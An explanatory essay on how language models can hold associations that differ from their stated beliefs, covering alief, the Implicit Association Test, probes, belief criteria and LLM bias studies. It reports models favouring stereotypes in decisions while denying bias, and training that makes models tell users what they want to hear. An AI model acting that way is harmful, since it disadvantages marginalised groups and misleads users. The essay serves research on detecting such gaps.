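# The gap between learned associations and stated beliefs in neural language models

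## Learned associations, stated beliefs and how a language model could hold both

Large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text which words and ideas go together. They also answer questions, including questions about themselves, but their answers do not always match the rest of their behaviour. A model can act on a link between two ideas, yet reject it or leave it out when asked directly. A *learned association* is a link, acquired in training, that makes one idea call up or favour another, whether or not the model would assert that link. A *stated belief* is what a model asserts or endorses when asked directly. Using this term does not imply that models believe things as people do.

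Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, to choose things such as hotels and washing machines for fictional characters, each with hidden preferences about attributes such as price and noise. Partway through training, the model's choices followed the hidden preferences closely (a correlation of 0.82). But its reports at that point of how heavily it weighted each attribute had a correlation of only about 0.25 with the weights inferred from its choices. Longer training closed most of this gap.

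The network may have held two kinds of state at that stage, one that determined its choices and another that determined its reports. Or it may have held only one, which both the choices and the reports reflected imperfectly. Philosophers and psychologists first debated this question about people, and most of the vocabulary comes from them.

### Alief and belief

Visitors who step onto the glass walkway at the Grand Canyon, 4,000 feet above the canyon floor, believe that it will hold, since nobody with a real doubt would walk on it. Some of them are frightened anyway. In *Alief and Belief*, the philosopher Tamar Gendler (2008) compares this with an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues. Their subjects ate a square of chocolate fudge and then saw two more pieces, one shaped like a disc and the other like realistic dog feces. They knew that the ingredients were identical,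 but they still balked at the piece shaped like feces.

Gendler calls the automatic state in such cases an *alief*. An alief combines a representation, a feeling and a readied action, such as the look of a cliff edge, fear and the impulse to retreat. Something in the person's surroundings or thoughts activates all three together. Gendler (2008), in *Alief in Action (and Reaction)*, describes alief more briefly as an innate or habitual propensity to respond to an apparent stimulus in a particular way.

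Gendler argues largely by ruling out more ordinary explanations. The person on the glass walkway is not deceiving others or herself, because she readily says that the glass is safe. Doubt is a poor explanation too, because she would bet on the glass being safe. Forgetting fails for a similar reason, as Gendler found when she searched her bag for her wallet, to put borrowed cash in it, while explaining that she had left the wallet at home.

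An experiment by Rozin's group matters more for language models than the walkway does. Subjects watched an experimenter pour sugar into two bottles, then labelled the bottles themselves, one as table sugar and the other as *not* sodium cyanide and *not* poison. They were reluctant to drink from the cup sweetened from the "not poison" bottle. Gendler concludes in the 2007 draft of *Alief and Belief* that alief responds to the cue regardless of the logic around it. Two phrases that a person knows to be equivalent can therefore set off quite different aliefs. Someone who learns that a belief is false will normally drop it, but an alief can persist and fade only as new habits form.

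The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* (2015) lists several critics who doubt that aliefs form a unified kind. The word is also hard to apply to machines, because Gendler's draft places alief in the brain of a conscious subject. The term "learned association" includes the associative part of her idea but leaves out the feeling, the bodily impulse and the consciousness.

### Implicit attitudes and the Implicit Association Test

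Psychologists came to a similar distinction through measurement. With a *direct measure*, researchers ask people for the content in question ("What do you think of group X?"). With an *indirect measure*, they infer it from performance on some other task. The word "implicit" has caused much trouble because psychologists use it for a kind of attitude, a family of tests, a kind of mental process and a kind of behaviour. If someone scores low on a questionnaire and high on an implicit test, the two tests disagree, but that doesn't establish that the person has two attitudes.

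The best-known indirect measure is the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Greenwald, McGhee and Schwartz (1998) introduce with a thought experiment in *Measuring Individual Differences in Implicit Cognition*. In the first task, a person says "hello" to male faces and male names, and "goodbye" to female faces and female names, as fast as possible, which is easy. In the second, the person says "hello" to male faces and *female* names, and "goodbye" to female faces and male names. Sorting only the faces or only the names is still easy, but combining them this way makes people slow and prone to mistakes, because they have well-established associations between faces and names of the same gender.

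The test itself has five steps. In the version with flowers and insects, participants

1. sort flower names from insect names with a left and a right key;
2. sort pleasant words from unpleasant ones with the same keys;
3. do both at once, so that, say, flowers and pleasant words share a key;
4. practise the flower and insect sorting with the keys swapped;
5. do both at once again, so that insects now share a key with pleasant words.

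The measure is the difference in speed between steps 3 and 5. A common way to score it, which *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures* describes, divides that difference by the spread of the person's response times:

$$D = \frac{\bar{t}_{\text{incongruent}} - \bar{t}_{\text{congruent}}}{s_{\text{all trials}}}$$

The two means are the average response times when the key pairings go against the expected association and when they agree with it, and *s* is the standard deviation over all critical trials. A positive *D* means the expected pairing was easier.

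Greenwald and colleagues found the expected effect for flowers and insects, which people have no reason to hide their feelings about. They also found an effect for race among white subjects who described themselves as unprejudiced. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in a later review of more than 700,000 participants, over 70% of white participants paired black faces with negative words and white faces with positive words more easily than the reverse.

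However, a slow response can have more than one cause. Older people tend to show larger effects on the race test, which could come from stronger associations or a weaker ability to override them, and the score alone can't separate the two. The score, *D*, also only compares two pairings and doesn't measure the absolute strength of either.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For any sequence of tokens it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In *pretraining*, engineers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its *weights*, the billions of numbers that define the network, so that the actual next token becomes more probable. Training pushes down the quantity

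$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where θ stands for the weights and *x<sub>t</sub>* for the token at position *t*. Truth appears nowhere in the formula. If "engineer" occurs more often near "he" than near "she", a model that reproduces the imbalance gets a lower loss than one that does not.

After pretraining alone, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers turn it into an assistant with further training, typically on example conversations and then by reinforcement learning, which makes the model more likely to produce replies that human raters or automatic graders score highly. This further training changes the same weights that pretraining set.

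After training, the weights normally stay fixed from one conversation to the next. *Activations* change with every input. The network is a stack of layers (Qwen3-32B has 64), and at each layer every token has a vector, typically thousands of numbers long, which the layer updates with information from the tokens before it. These vectors are the activations. From the last one the network computes a score *z<sub>i</sub>* for each possible next token *i*, and converts the scores into probabilities:

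$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

The program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The *temperature* *T* controls how random the draw is; when it is close to zero, the program almost always picks the most probable token. A printed answer is therefore a single sample, and researchers who want more can read the probabilities directly, as Atkinson and colleagues did for their model's choices. Response times are of little use because an ordinary model uses the same layers whether a pairing is familiar or strange, so association tests for models have to use probabilities, word choices or the geometry of the vectors.

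To look for information that never reaches the output, researchers use a *probe*, a small classifier that they train on activations. Suppose they want to know whether a network registers the truth of the statements it reads. They feed it statements that they know to be true or false, record the activation vector **h** at some layer, and fit a weight vector **w** and a constant *b* so that

$$P(\text{true} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b)}}$$

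comes out near 1 for the true statements and near 0 for the false ones. Then they try the probe on statements that it has not seen. The probe is *linear* because it only takes a weighted sum of the activations before squashing the result into a probability. Good accuracy shows that the activations carry something that goes with truth in those examples. It does not show that the network uses this information when it answers, and the "something" could be a neighbour of truth, such as how often people write sentences of that sort.

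### Why the two can come apart

Pretraining rewards a model for absorbing the regularities of text, including many that people would not openly defend. Assistant training then adjusts the model's replies, and developers worried about prejudice will naturally include questions that are recognisably about it. In their survey *Implicit Bias in LLMs*, Lin and Li (2025) credit such guardrails for current models' strong performance on explicit tests of bias. They describe a model that rejects the suggestion that men are better leaders but may still favour male candidates for a leadership post. Training the model to reject the suggestion does not guarantee that its choice of candidate will also change, because the two prompts look different and training need never pair them.

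A gap is not guaranteed either. The model uses the same weights for every prompt, so training on one kind of prompt often changes its behaviour on others. In the hotel experiment, the model's reports eventually became accurate even though the researchers had trained only its choices. Researchers have to test how far a change spreads in each case.

### Four claims and the single-state reading

Writers on this subject often run together four claims that need different evidence.

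The *hidden-knowledge claim* is that a model's internals contain correct information that its outputs don't express. The natural evidence for this is a probe that is more accurate than the model's own answers. But a person keeping a secret also has correct information they don't express, and they have no alief about it, so hidden knowledge alone doesn't indicate two kinds of state.

According to the *cue-bound claim*, a language model shows some knowledge only under particular wordings or in particular tasks, and cannot use it as a premise elsewhere. People's response to the "not poison" label is similar, although the subjects thought their own response foolish, while a model's cued answer may be correct. Human beliefs may also be less integrated than they seem. The entry on belief in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes theories on which people store beliefs in separate fragments,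 so that updating one fragment does not change related beliefs in another. Whether cue-bound knowledge counts as belief therefore depends on how much integration belief requires.

The *indirect-bias claim* is that indirect measures show a bias where direct ones show little or none, as with the IAT. This pattern doesn't tell us whether a model can accurately report its own behavior. A model might answer general questions about men and women even-handedly but, when asked how it ranks job candidates, correctly report that it leans towards men.

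The remaining claim, the *undescribed-disposition claim*, is that behaviour follows a disposition the model cannot describe. The early Qwen checkpoint is an example, but the claim does not hold in every case. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews work in which models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking when asked. Even a correct description may not draw on the process that makes the model's decisions, since training might have added a stored fact about the model's preferences that the model repeats (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026).

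The *two-state reading* explains some or all of these patterns by positing two separate states, one like an association and one like a belief. The *single-state reading* holds that there is one underlying state, and that direct and indirect measures of it have different errors. The MODE model in psychology (for "motivation and opportunity as determinants") is a developed version of the single-state reading. It holds that a person has one attitude towards a thing, which shows plainly when she lacks the time or a reason to deliberate. A questionnaire gives her both, so her answers can differ from that attitude.

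Some of the disagreement between measures could be mere noise. If two instruments measure exactly the same thing with reliabilities ρ₁ and ρ₂ (the share of each one's variation that is not random error), the correlation to expect between them is only

$$r = \sqrt{\rho_1 \rho_2}$$

If two measures have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the highest correlation we can expect between them is about 0.55. In people, direct and indirect measures correlate at roughly 0.2 to 0.25, so noise would have to be very heavy to explain the low correlation by itself. But studies that compare a test of one thing with a questionnaire about another also lower the figure.

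The way answers are sampled can also make two measurements of the same model state differ. Suppose that "he" has a probability of 0.6 after some sentence and "she" has 0.4. The probabilities show a mild preference, but someone who samples answers at a temperature near zero sees "he" every time and may report an extreme preference.

Random error does not easily explain gaps that always run in the same direction. If models regularly look fairer under direct questions than under indirect ones, the single-state reading has to include a systematic shift in the direct answers, and assistant training is an obvious source of one. The two readings then become similar, because a learned habit of giving a certain reply resembles a second state. Eric Schwitzgebel (2008), in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, resists this choice in the human case. He argues that a person who sincerely affirms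 racial equality but often acts otherwise is in an "in-between" state of belief, so neither "she believes it" nor "she doesn't" is quite right. Gendler denies that her own cases are like this, since the person walking on the glass has no mixed view about whether it will hold.

Experiments that change one measure and track the other are more informative than measuring both once. Suppose researchers could change a model's associations without changing its considered answers, and in another experiment change those answers, and what the model infers from them, without changing its associations. The view that a single state produces both would then be hard to defend. A change in the direct answers alone would be weak evidence, because retraining the model's replies would produce it whether the model had one state or two.

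## What would make an internal state a belief rather than an association

When a model's answer changes, its belief may have changed, or the model may only have learned a new way of replying. To find out which, researchers have to look for other signs of belief, such as whether the model uses the claim as a premise or revises it in response to evidence. Philosophers worked out most of these signs for people decades before language models existed.

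### Stich's two marks of belief

In *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, Stich (1978) asks what separates beliefs from the many mental states that help produce them, which he calls *subdoxastic*, meaning below the level of belief. One of his examples comes from the vision researcher Béla Julesz, who showed people two copies of a random pattern of black and white dots, one to each eye. Identical copies looked flat. When Julesz shifted a section of one copy sideways, that section seemed to lie in front of the rest or behind it. Something in the visual system must register the shift, but the viewers couldn't say why some dots looked nearer. Similarly, native speakers can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the grammatical rule it breaks.

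Stich thinks that subdoxastic states lack two features of belief. The first is access, which means that a normal, cooperative adult who believes something will generally say so if you ask her about it. The second is *inferential integration*, which means that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. Suppose that a speaker's brain stores some rule of grammar, *r*, and that she comes to believe that if *r* holds, Chomsky is seriously mistaken. A linguist who also believes *r* will conclude that Chomsky is mistaken, but the ordinary speaker will not, even though her brain uses *r* whenever she listens to someone. Inference from beliefs to subdoxastic states is just as limited. She could come to believe from an instrument reading that a dot has shifted on her retina, but the reading would not put her visual system into the state that registers the shift.

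Stich allows exceptions to the requirement that people be able to report their beliefs. If some mechanism actively blocked a person from reporting a state, as psychoanalysts suppose, Stich might still count the state as a belief. Assistant training could similarly block a language model from reporting a belief, so a refusal to answer doesn't show that the model lacks the belief.

A question can also create a belief. In experiments by E. H. Hess, men found a photograph of a girl more attractive when it was retouched to enlarge her pupils, but they generally could not say how it differed from the original. Some might have noticed the pupils if asked about them, but Stich thinks they would then have formed a new belief rather than recovered one they already had. A leading question might do the same to a language model, so a correct answer is poor evidence of what the model was using before it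 was asked.

Gilbert Harman would have called all these states beliefs. He argued that perception is a chain of inferences that starts at the retina, and that whatever takes part in inference is a belief. Stich accepts that the chain may be inferential, but holds that states other than beliefs can take part in it. Neural networks compute one intermediate result from another at every layer, so if Harman is right, a great many of those results are beliefs.

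Stich suspected that access and integration go together for a reason, though he could not say what it was. A later essay that shares his title, *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*, describes a hypothetical person who has access without integration. This person is ready to judge that a principle of syntax is true, and believes that if it is true then Chomsky is mistaken, but is not disposed to conclude that Chomsky is mistaken. Anyone can turn this thought experiment into an actual test of a language model by asking the model for a fact and then giving it a problem that depends on that fact.

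### Knowledge in the system and knowledge to the system

Andy Clark and Annette Karmiloff-Smith made a similar distinction for neural networks in *The Cognizer's Innards* (1993). A network stores what it learns about a subject in one mesh of connections, so it is hard to extract one piece and use it for something else. Dennett's commentary on their paper, *Learning and Labeling* (1993), quotes their conclusion that this is "knowledge in the system" but "not yet knowledge to the system". They thought that human minds go further by re-representing what they have learned in a form they can apply to other tasks. James McClelland had built a network that modelled how children learn to predict which way a balance scale will tip. He recalls in Thomas, Mareschal and Knowland's *Taking Development Seriously* that Karmiloff-Smith considered this redescription the more important part, and that work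 like his had not addressed it.

Dennett agrees that the step matters, but he thinks it depends on language. Clark and Karmiloff-Smith had already objected that theories of this kind get the order backwards, because they saw language as a product of the capacity for redescription. In reply, Dennett sketches how language could come first. A small child repeats "Hot! Don't touch the stove!" before the words mean much to her. The words become familiar objects that she can recall and compare, and in time they turn into concepts. In his view, a polar bear is expert at dealing with snow but cannot consider snow in general because it has no language.

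Language models complicate both accounts. They produce words from the start of training, and each word a model writes becomes part of its input. Once it has written "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris", it can work with that sentence, even if it could not have used the stored link directly. But neither fluency nor flexible behaviour proves that redescription has happened. Dennett's child says "hot" before she understands it, and Dennett warns against exaggerating how rigid embedded knowledge is, since a trained pianist will probably be better than a beginner at playing organ pedals with her feet.

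### Negation and evidence

In Rozin's experiment, people reacted to the "not poison" label almost as if the "not" were missing. Madva (2016), in *Why Implicit Attitudes Are (Probably) Not Beliefs*, bases a general argument on such failures. He holds that every belief must be sensitive to logical form, which requires responding to elements such as "not" and "if" in a person's other thoughts, and that implicit attitudes seem to lack this sensitivity. Spaulding (2021), in *Beliefs and biases*, cites for this argument a study by Gawronski and colleagues, which found that people formed equivalent implicit attitudes from a piece of information and from its negation.

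Madva suggests that implicit attitudes respond only to the order in which people think, see or hear things. A state like that could register that "tower" came before "Paris" without registering that the tower is *in* Paris. Madva put "probably" in his title because he thinks gaps in the experiments leave the matter open.

Critics of the idea that implicit biases are beliefs also point out that telling someone that men and women are equally intelligent does not remove an implicit bias, and that many of the methods that do reduce one work for only a few hours or days. Defenders answer that many ordinary beliefs also resist evidence, and we still call them beliefs. Examples include parents' belief that their children are the cleverest around, belief in conspiracies, and the belief that walking under ladders brings bad luck.

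Spaulding thinks that both sides have moved too fast, because nobody can say whether evidence bears on a state without knowing what the state represents. A man who says that pit bulls are dangerous but is relaxed around pit bull puppies may seem to have an unstable belief when he only means pit bulls that their owners have abused. Likewise, a link between "woman" and "family-oriented" could represent that family comes to mind easily, that most women are family-oriented, or that being family-oriented explains other things about women. These links would behave differently if the conversation turned to female Wall Street bankers. The first would shift with slight changes of setting, the second would shift in predictable ways, and the third would be the most likely to survive. Measuring the strength of a model's link between "engineer" and "he" likewise does not show what that link represents.

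Her point weakens the argument from evidence more than the argument from negation. Describing a person's belief more exactly can explain why a statistic doesn't change it, but it is much harder to think of a belief that someone would form equally well from a claim and from its denial.

### Carrying information and aiming at truth

*Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) argues that a language model could store information, and even represent the world, without having beliefs. The paper points out that a dictionary contains information about the world and tracks in the snow carry information about which animals have passed, but neither believes anything.

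Hofweber and colleagues think pretraining does not give a model's internal states a standard of correctness. If I falsely believe that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, my belief is defective, whereas merely imagining it is not. Pretraining rewards a model only for predicting text, so a false but simple picture of the world would serve that purpose better than a true one if it predicted the text better. They conclude that a model with only this training may have no beliefs. They argue that further training can change this when human raters reward truthful answers, because truth then becomes part of what the internal states are for.

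Such training may not supply a standard of truth. Raters can only reward what seems true to them, and Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe the same training as making models better at telling users what they want to hear. The view also seems to have an odd consequence. If two networks had identical weights but only one had acquired them through training for truthfulness, only that one might have beliefs, even though both would behave identically in every experiment.

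Murray Shanahan goes further in a passage that Herrmann and Levinstein quote, where he reports the view that a bare language model does not really know anything because all it fundamentally does is predict sequences. If so, talk of what a model "believes" is misleading. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that what a system was trained to do does not settle how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproducing, yet they track the truth in many matters because doing so helps them reproduce. A network might likewise track truth because that helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues could accept all of this and still deny that the network has beliefs, since for them tracking truth as a means to something else is not enough. Experiments can show whether a network tracks truth but can't settle whether having beliefs requires doing so for the right reason.

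### Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions

Economists have a neat way of getting people to reveal how strongly they believe something. They ask for a probability *x* and pay 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim turns out true and 1 − *x*² if it turns out false. Someone whose real degree of belief is *p* expects to receive

$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)\,[1-x^2] = 1 - p + 2px - x^2$$

which is highest when *x* = *p*, so honesty pays best. A language model cannot collect the money, and it is unclear whether it would care about it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose to look inside the network for a representation of truth, some way in which it marks sentences as true or false and uses the mark to decide what to write. They set four conditions for calling such a representation belief-like, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

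*Accuracy* requires that the representation be mostly right about matters on which the model should have true beliefs, such as the capital of France, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs well. But a representation of something other than truth, such as "most Westerners believe this" or "this is easy to verify online", can also be accurate on the available test sentences, since both coincide with truth on settled facts. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein tested probes that Azaria and Mitchell had developed on sentences without negations. When they added sentences with "not", accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

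*Coherence* requires that the representation treat related sentences consistently. If it gives degrees of belief, these should obey the rules of probability, including

$$P(\text{not } A) = 1 - P(A), \qquad P(A \text{ and } B) \le P(A)$$

If an internal state is a belion about whether a claim is true, it should assign the same truth value to "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup". Researchers can check this kind of coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model's confidence in "even" and in "odd" should add up to one. However, a state that tracks whether most Westerners believe a claim, rather than whether it is true, could also pass these tests.

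*Uniformity* requires that one method of reading the representation work across subjects. If a probe can tell true statements from false ones about cities but fails on plants, or works on plants only when its direction is reversed, the representation is not uniform. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that this condition is partly for researchers' convenience, since a network could track truth in a piecemeal way that is hard to read.

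*Use* requires that the model rely on the representation in producing its output. Suppose a model recommends an umbrella to someone going out in the rain. Researchers could change its activations so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false, and see whether it now recommends a newspaper instead. The test is harder when nobody knows the model's goal, because a true belief is as useful for deceiving people as for informing them.

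None of the four conditions requires that the model be able to say what it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein would count a representation that met all four as a belief even if it never reached the model's answers. Stich considers access to a belief central to its being one, so he would want to know what was keeping the representation from the answers.

### Belief as whatever best predicts action

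*Interpretationists* hold that a system believes whatever we have to attribute to it, along with suitable desires, to make the best sense of what it does, so they require no particular representation inside the network. Herrmann and Levinstein trace this approach to Donald Davidson and David Lewis, who both thought that interpretation needs a principle of charity. In Davidson's version, we start by assuming that the other party is right about most things, such as whether it is raining, and work out the rest from there.

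On an interpretationist view, a model believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if attributing that belief to it helps predict its travel advice, translations and quiz answers. Herrmann and Levinstein doubted in 2024 that models' behavior was varied enough to support such attributions. That objection is weaker now that developers use models as agents, which carry out long tasks with tools and leave a record of their choices. A harder problem arises if a model's choices change with the wording of the task, because no single belief will then predict them. Researchers can test for this by checking whether one hidden variable accounts for the model's answers across wordings.

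Interpretationists also have to decide what someone believes when their speech and actions conflict. Marley-Payne, in *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief*, argues that only one of the two can then be part of what belief is. He opposes the intellectualists, who choose speech and hold that people believe what they say. Speech and action are harder to separate in a language model, because it does both by producing tokens. A statement that men and women make equally good engineers and a ranking of job applicants are both text, and differ mainly in the task the model was given.

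### Which entity holds the belief

"The model" could mean several things, including the set of weights or a single conversation. Suppose two people use the same chatbot. One asks where the Eiffel Tower is and gets "Paris". The other first tells it that, according to an encyclopedia, the tower is in Rome, and gets "Rome" for the rest of the conversation. If the believer is the set of weights, either it has contradicted itself or it only tends to answer "Paris" unless someone says otherwise. If each conversation is a separate believer, one is right and the other is wrong, but neither has contradicted itself.

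In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) study beliefs at the level of the conversation, treating them as formed while a model writes a reply. Herrmann and Levinstein recognise that a model's beliefs might change in training as well as during a conversation, and they hesitate to require that beliefs stay the same when the weights change.

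The believer could also be a *persona*, the character a model presents. A model playing a medieval monk will deny having heard of an iron tower in Paris. The monk doesn't know about the tower, but the network that produces his lines may well carry information about it. This is no more a contradiction than when a novelist has a character say something she thinks is false.

If a bias belongs to the weights and the denial of it belongs to the assistant persona, the gap between associations and stated beliefs is not a conflict within a single believer. But the persona is produced by the same weights. When the assistant ranks job applicants, the weights' bias shapes the ranking, and it would be strange to say that the assistant had no part in it. Researchers can at least avoid creating a gap by accident if they measure associations and stated beliefs with the same weights and instructions, each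 in a fresh conversation.

### Five tests, with the Eiffel Tower as an example

These accounts disagree about what belief is, but together they suggest five practical tests. The descriptions below show how each test could apply to the claim that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and how well a mere association between the two names would do. A false belief is still a belief, so a model that believed the tower was in Rome should pass all five with "Rome" in place of "Paris".

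| Test | Trial | What an association alone could do |
|---|---|---|
| Reportability | Ask where the Eiffel Tower is. | Give the right answer, because the tower's name calls up "Paris". |
| Use in inference | Say that a key is in the blue box if the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and in the red box if not. Ask where the key is. | Guess, because nothing links the tower with blue. |
| Negation and direction | Ask whether it is true that the tower is *not* in Paris. Then ask which iron tower is in Paris. | Accept the false sentence, because the names still match, and perhaps fail to get from the city to the tower. |
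| Response to evidence | Say that the tower has moved to Rome, citing first an encyclopedia and then an anonymous post. | Move towards "Rome" by the same amount each time. |
| Effect on action | Ask for a travel plan to see the tower. | Choose Paris, because the words go together. |

The first and last tests are easy to pass for the wrong reason. The key problem is harder to pass that way because the connection with the boxes is newly made up, so the model cannot have learned it from its training text. Reverse questions matter because changing a model's answer about where the tower stands may not change its answer about what stands in Paris. The evidence test needs care because a model with a firm belief may reasonably ignore both sources.

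Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues ran experiments close to the last two tests on two open models, Llama-3 70B and Gemma-3 27B. They gave the models questions of fact along with false answers, which they attributed to sources such as *Encyclopedia Britannica* or an anonymous Reddit post. As a model reasoned, they took its activations and inserted them into a separate run of the same model, which turned them into text. They then counted how often each competing answer appeared:

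$$\text{BD}(g,b) = \frac{1}{|g|\,L} \sum_i \sum_\ell \psi(h_i^\ell, b)$$

Here *g* is the reply, |*g*| is its length in tokens, *L* is the number of layers, and ψ is 1 if the word for answer *b* appears in text decoded from the activation *h* at token *i* and layer *ℓ*, and 0 otherwise. This score, called *belief dominance*, changed systematically with what the models were told. Altering the activations to strengthen a chosen answer steered the model to that answer in 66.7% to 85.4% of cases.

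So the activations the researchers altered do affect what the models answer. But the score records only whether "Paris" or "Rome" appears in the answer, and a strong association would also produce the word. Asking about the key after the same intervention would be more informative. If strengthening "Rome" changed only the city the model named, the researchers might have altered only an association. If the model also went to the red box, they would have changed something it reasons from.

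## Indirect association tests compared with direct questions

Developers train language models to avoid saying stereotypical things, such as that women belong at home, so stereotypes are a natural place to look for a gap between what a model associates and what it asserts. Most researchers who look for this gap adapt the Implicit Association Test, replacing response times with other measures.

### From word vectors to word lists

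The earliest adaptation used *word embeddings*, lists of numbers that older language systems assigned to words according to the other words they appeared near. As Lin and Li recount, Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan replaced speed with closeness in *Semantics Derived Automatically from Language Corpora Contain Human-like Biases* (2017). Their Word Embedding Association Test measures how much closer a word's vector **w** is to one set of attribute words, *A*, than to another, *B*:

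$$s(\mathbf{w},A,B) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{a}) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(\mathbf{w},\mathbf{b})$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. If *A* holds pleasant words and *B* unpleasant ones, flower names should get a higher *s* on average than insect names.

A test that measures associations between a model's word vectors asks no question, so its result can't depend on how the model interprets one. The test is harder to apply to current models because a word's vector changes with the sentence around it, and companies rarely give outsiders access to the activations of their commercial models. Abramski, Rossetti and Stella (2025), in *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs*, also cite studies in which scores from a model's vectors did not always match the bias it showed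 when performing tasks.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, moved the test into the prompt. They gave a model a shuffled list of words such as "wedding" and "office" and told it to write either "Julia" or "Ben" after each one. If *H* is the set of home words, *O* the set of office words, and *N* counts the pairings, the score is

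$$\text{bias} = \frac{N(\text{Julia},H)}{N(\text{Julia},H)+N(\text{Julia},O)} + \frac{N(\text{Ben},O)}{N(\text{Ben},H)+N(\text{Ben},O)} - 1$$

Suppose the list has seven home words and seven office words, and a model gives Julia six home words and two office words. That leaves Ben with one home word and five office words. The model's score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1, or about 0.58. A model that sorted every word by the stereotype would score 1, one that reversed the stereotype would score −1, and one that gave both names an even mixture of home and office words would score 0.

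Bai and colleagues ran the test on eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Llama family, using 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health. The published version, *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025), reports a consistent bias on 19 of the 21. GPT-4 wrote "white" after all eight pleasant words on one list and "black" after all eight unpleasant ones, a score of 1. On a list of school subjects, it assigned five humanities and two sciences to "girl" and two humanities and five sciences to "boy", a score of 0.43. The smallest models generally showed less bias than the large ones.

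### Direct answers and decisions

Bai and colleagues gave GPT-4 three existing tests of bias to find out what it would say when asked directly. One test includes questions that cannot be answered from the information given, such as which of two unemployed people, one black and one white, didn't work hard enough to keep their job. 98% of the time, GPT-4 correctly answered that it lacked the information. It also wrote about different groups in similar tones and treated them almost alike in 70 yes-or-no decisions. The researchers ran these tests only on GPT-4, not on all eight models, so the gap is best documented for GPT-4.

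However, the direct questions and the word lists differed in more than directness. GPT-4 could answer "not enough info" to a question about unemployed people, but the word-list task had no such option. Bai and colleagues found that the models refused about 20% of the decision tasks but none of the word lists.

Those decisions tested whether the associations matter in practice. In one, GPT-4 wrote short profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, then suggested who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management. It tended to choose Julia for the weddings workshop. Across all eight models, choices disadvantaged the marginalised group more often than chance, though the bias was weaker than in the word pairings. Comparing two people affected the results. When GPT-4 considered one person at a time and answered yes or no, it approved of female students studying science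 91% of the time, compared with 100% for the humanities.

Bai and colleagues then tested whether the association score predicted the decision. In GPT-4, a score one point higher multiplied the odds of a discriminatory choice by about 2.7. If half the choices were discriminatory at a score of 0, about 73% would be at a score of 1. But GPT-4 did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word pairings were part of the input when it made the decision. After writing "wedding – Julia", it may give Julia the wedding workshop only because that matches the earlier pairing. Bai and colleagues combined the tasks because studies of people compare both measures within one person. Researchers could avoid this problem by running the tasks in separate conversations and comparing average scores across many stereotypes.

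### Whether the model recognises the topic

"Black" and "white" can mean colours or races, and a model may pair "black" with "horrible" because darkness has bad connotations. In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) tested how much this ambiguity matters, using 9,232 prompts with indirect and direct versions matched for length, word order and content. An indirect prompt told the model to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "wallet" and "revolver", while a direct one asked how much it agreed that black goes with revolver and white with wallet.

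They gave these prompts to two versions of Llama 3 70B, one only pretrained and one also trained as an assistant. Assistant training cut agreement with the stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%, but raised the share of stereotyped pairings from 64.1% to 91.4%, where random pairing would give 50%. Because the two measures moved in opposite directions, they are unlikely to reflect a single attitude measured with random error.

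The two kinds of prompt may have been about different things. When Sun and colleagues replaced "black" and "white" with names such as DeShawn and Jake, the assistant version's stereotyped pairings fell to 38.5%, below chance. When they kept "black" and "white" but stated that the words were colours, the figure was 93.6%, almost the same as with no label. The assistant version apparently responded to the words as colours unless something marked them as races.

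Sun and colleagues looked for the same pattern inside a smaller model, Llama 3 8B. They copied the activations for "black" and "white" from the word task into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. The assistant version's answers favoured colour about as strongly as when the activations came from a prompt explicitly about colours, while the pretrained version's answers showed almost no preference. When the researchers replaced these activations during the word task with ones from a phrase about race, the assistant version's stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%.

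Sun and colleagues conclude that assistant training made the model overlook race, so its safeguards were not triggered. But if the model read the words as colours, its pairing of "black" with "revolver" is poor evidence of how it treats black people, since many guns are black. The 71.2% that remained is harder to explain this way, although the intervention may not have removed the colour reading completely.

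A test with unambiguous words avoids this problem. In *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026) told seven models to pair good and bad words with "transgender" or "cisgender" (not transgender). The words covered eight categories, such as morality and appearance, in both English and Spanish. The models showed no bias when asked directly, but in most categories they paired more of the bad words with "transgender". They almost certainly detected that the list was about gender identity, but may not have identified the sorting as a test of prejudice.

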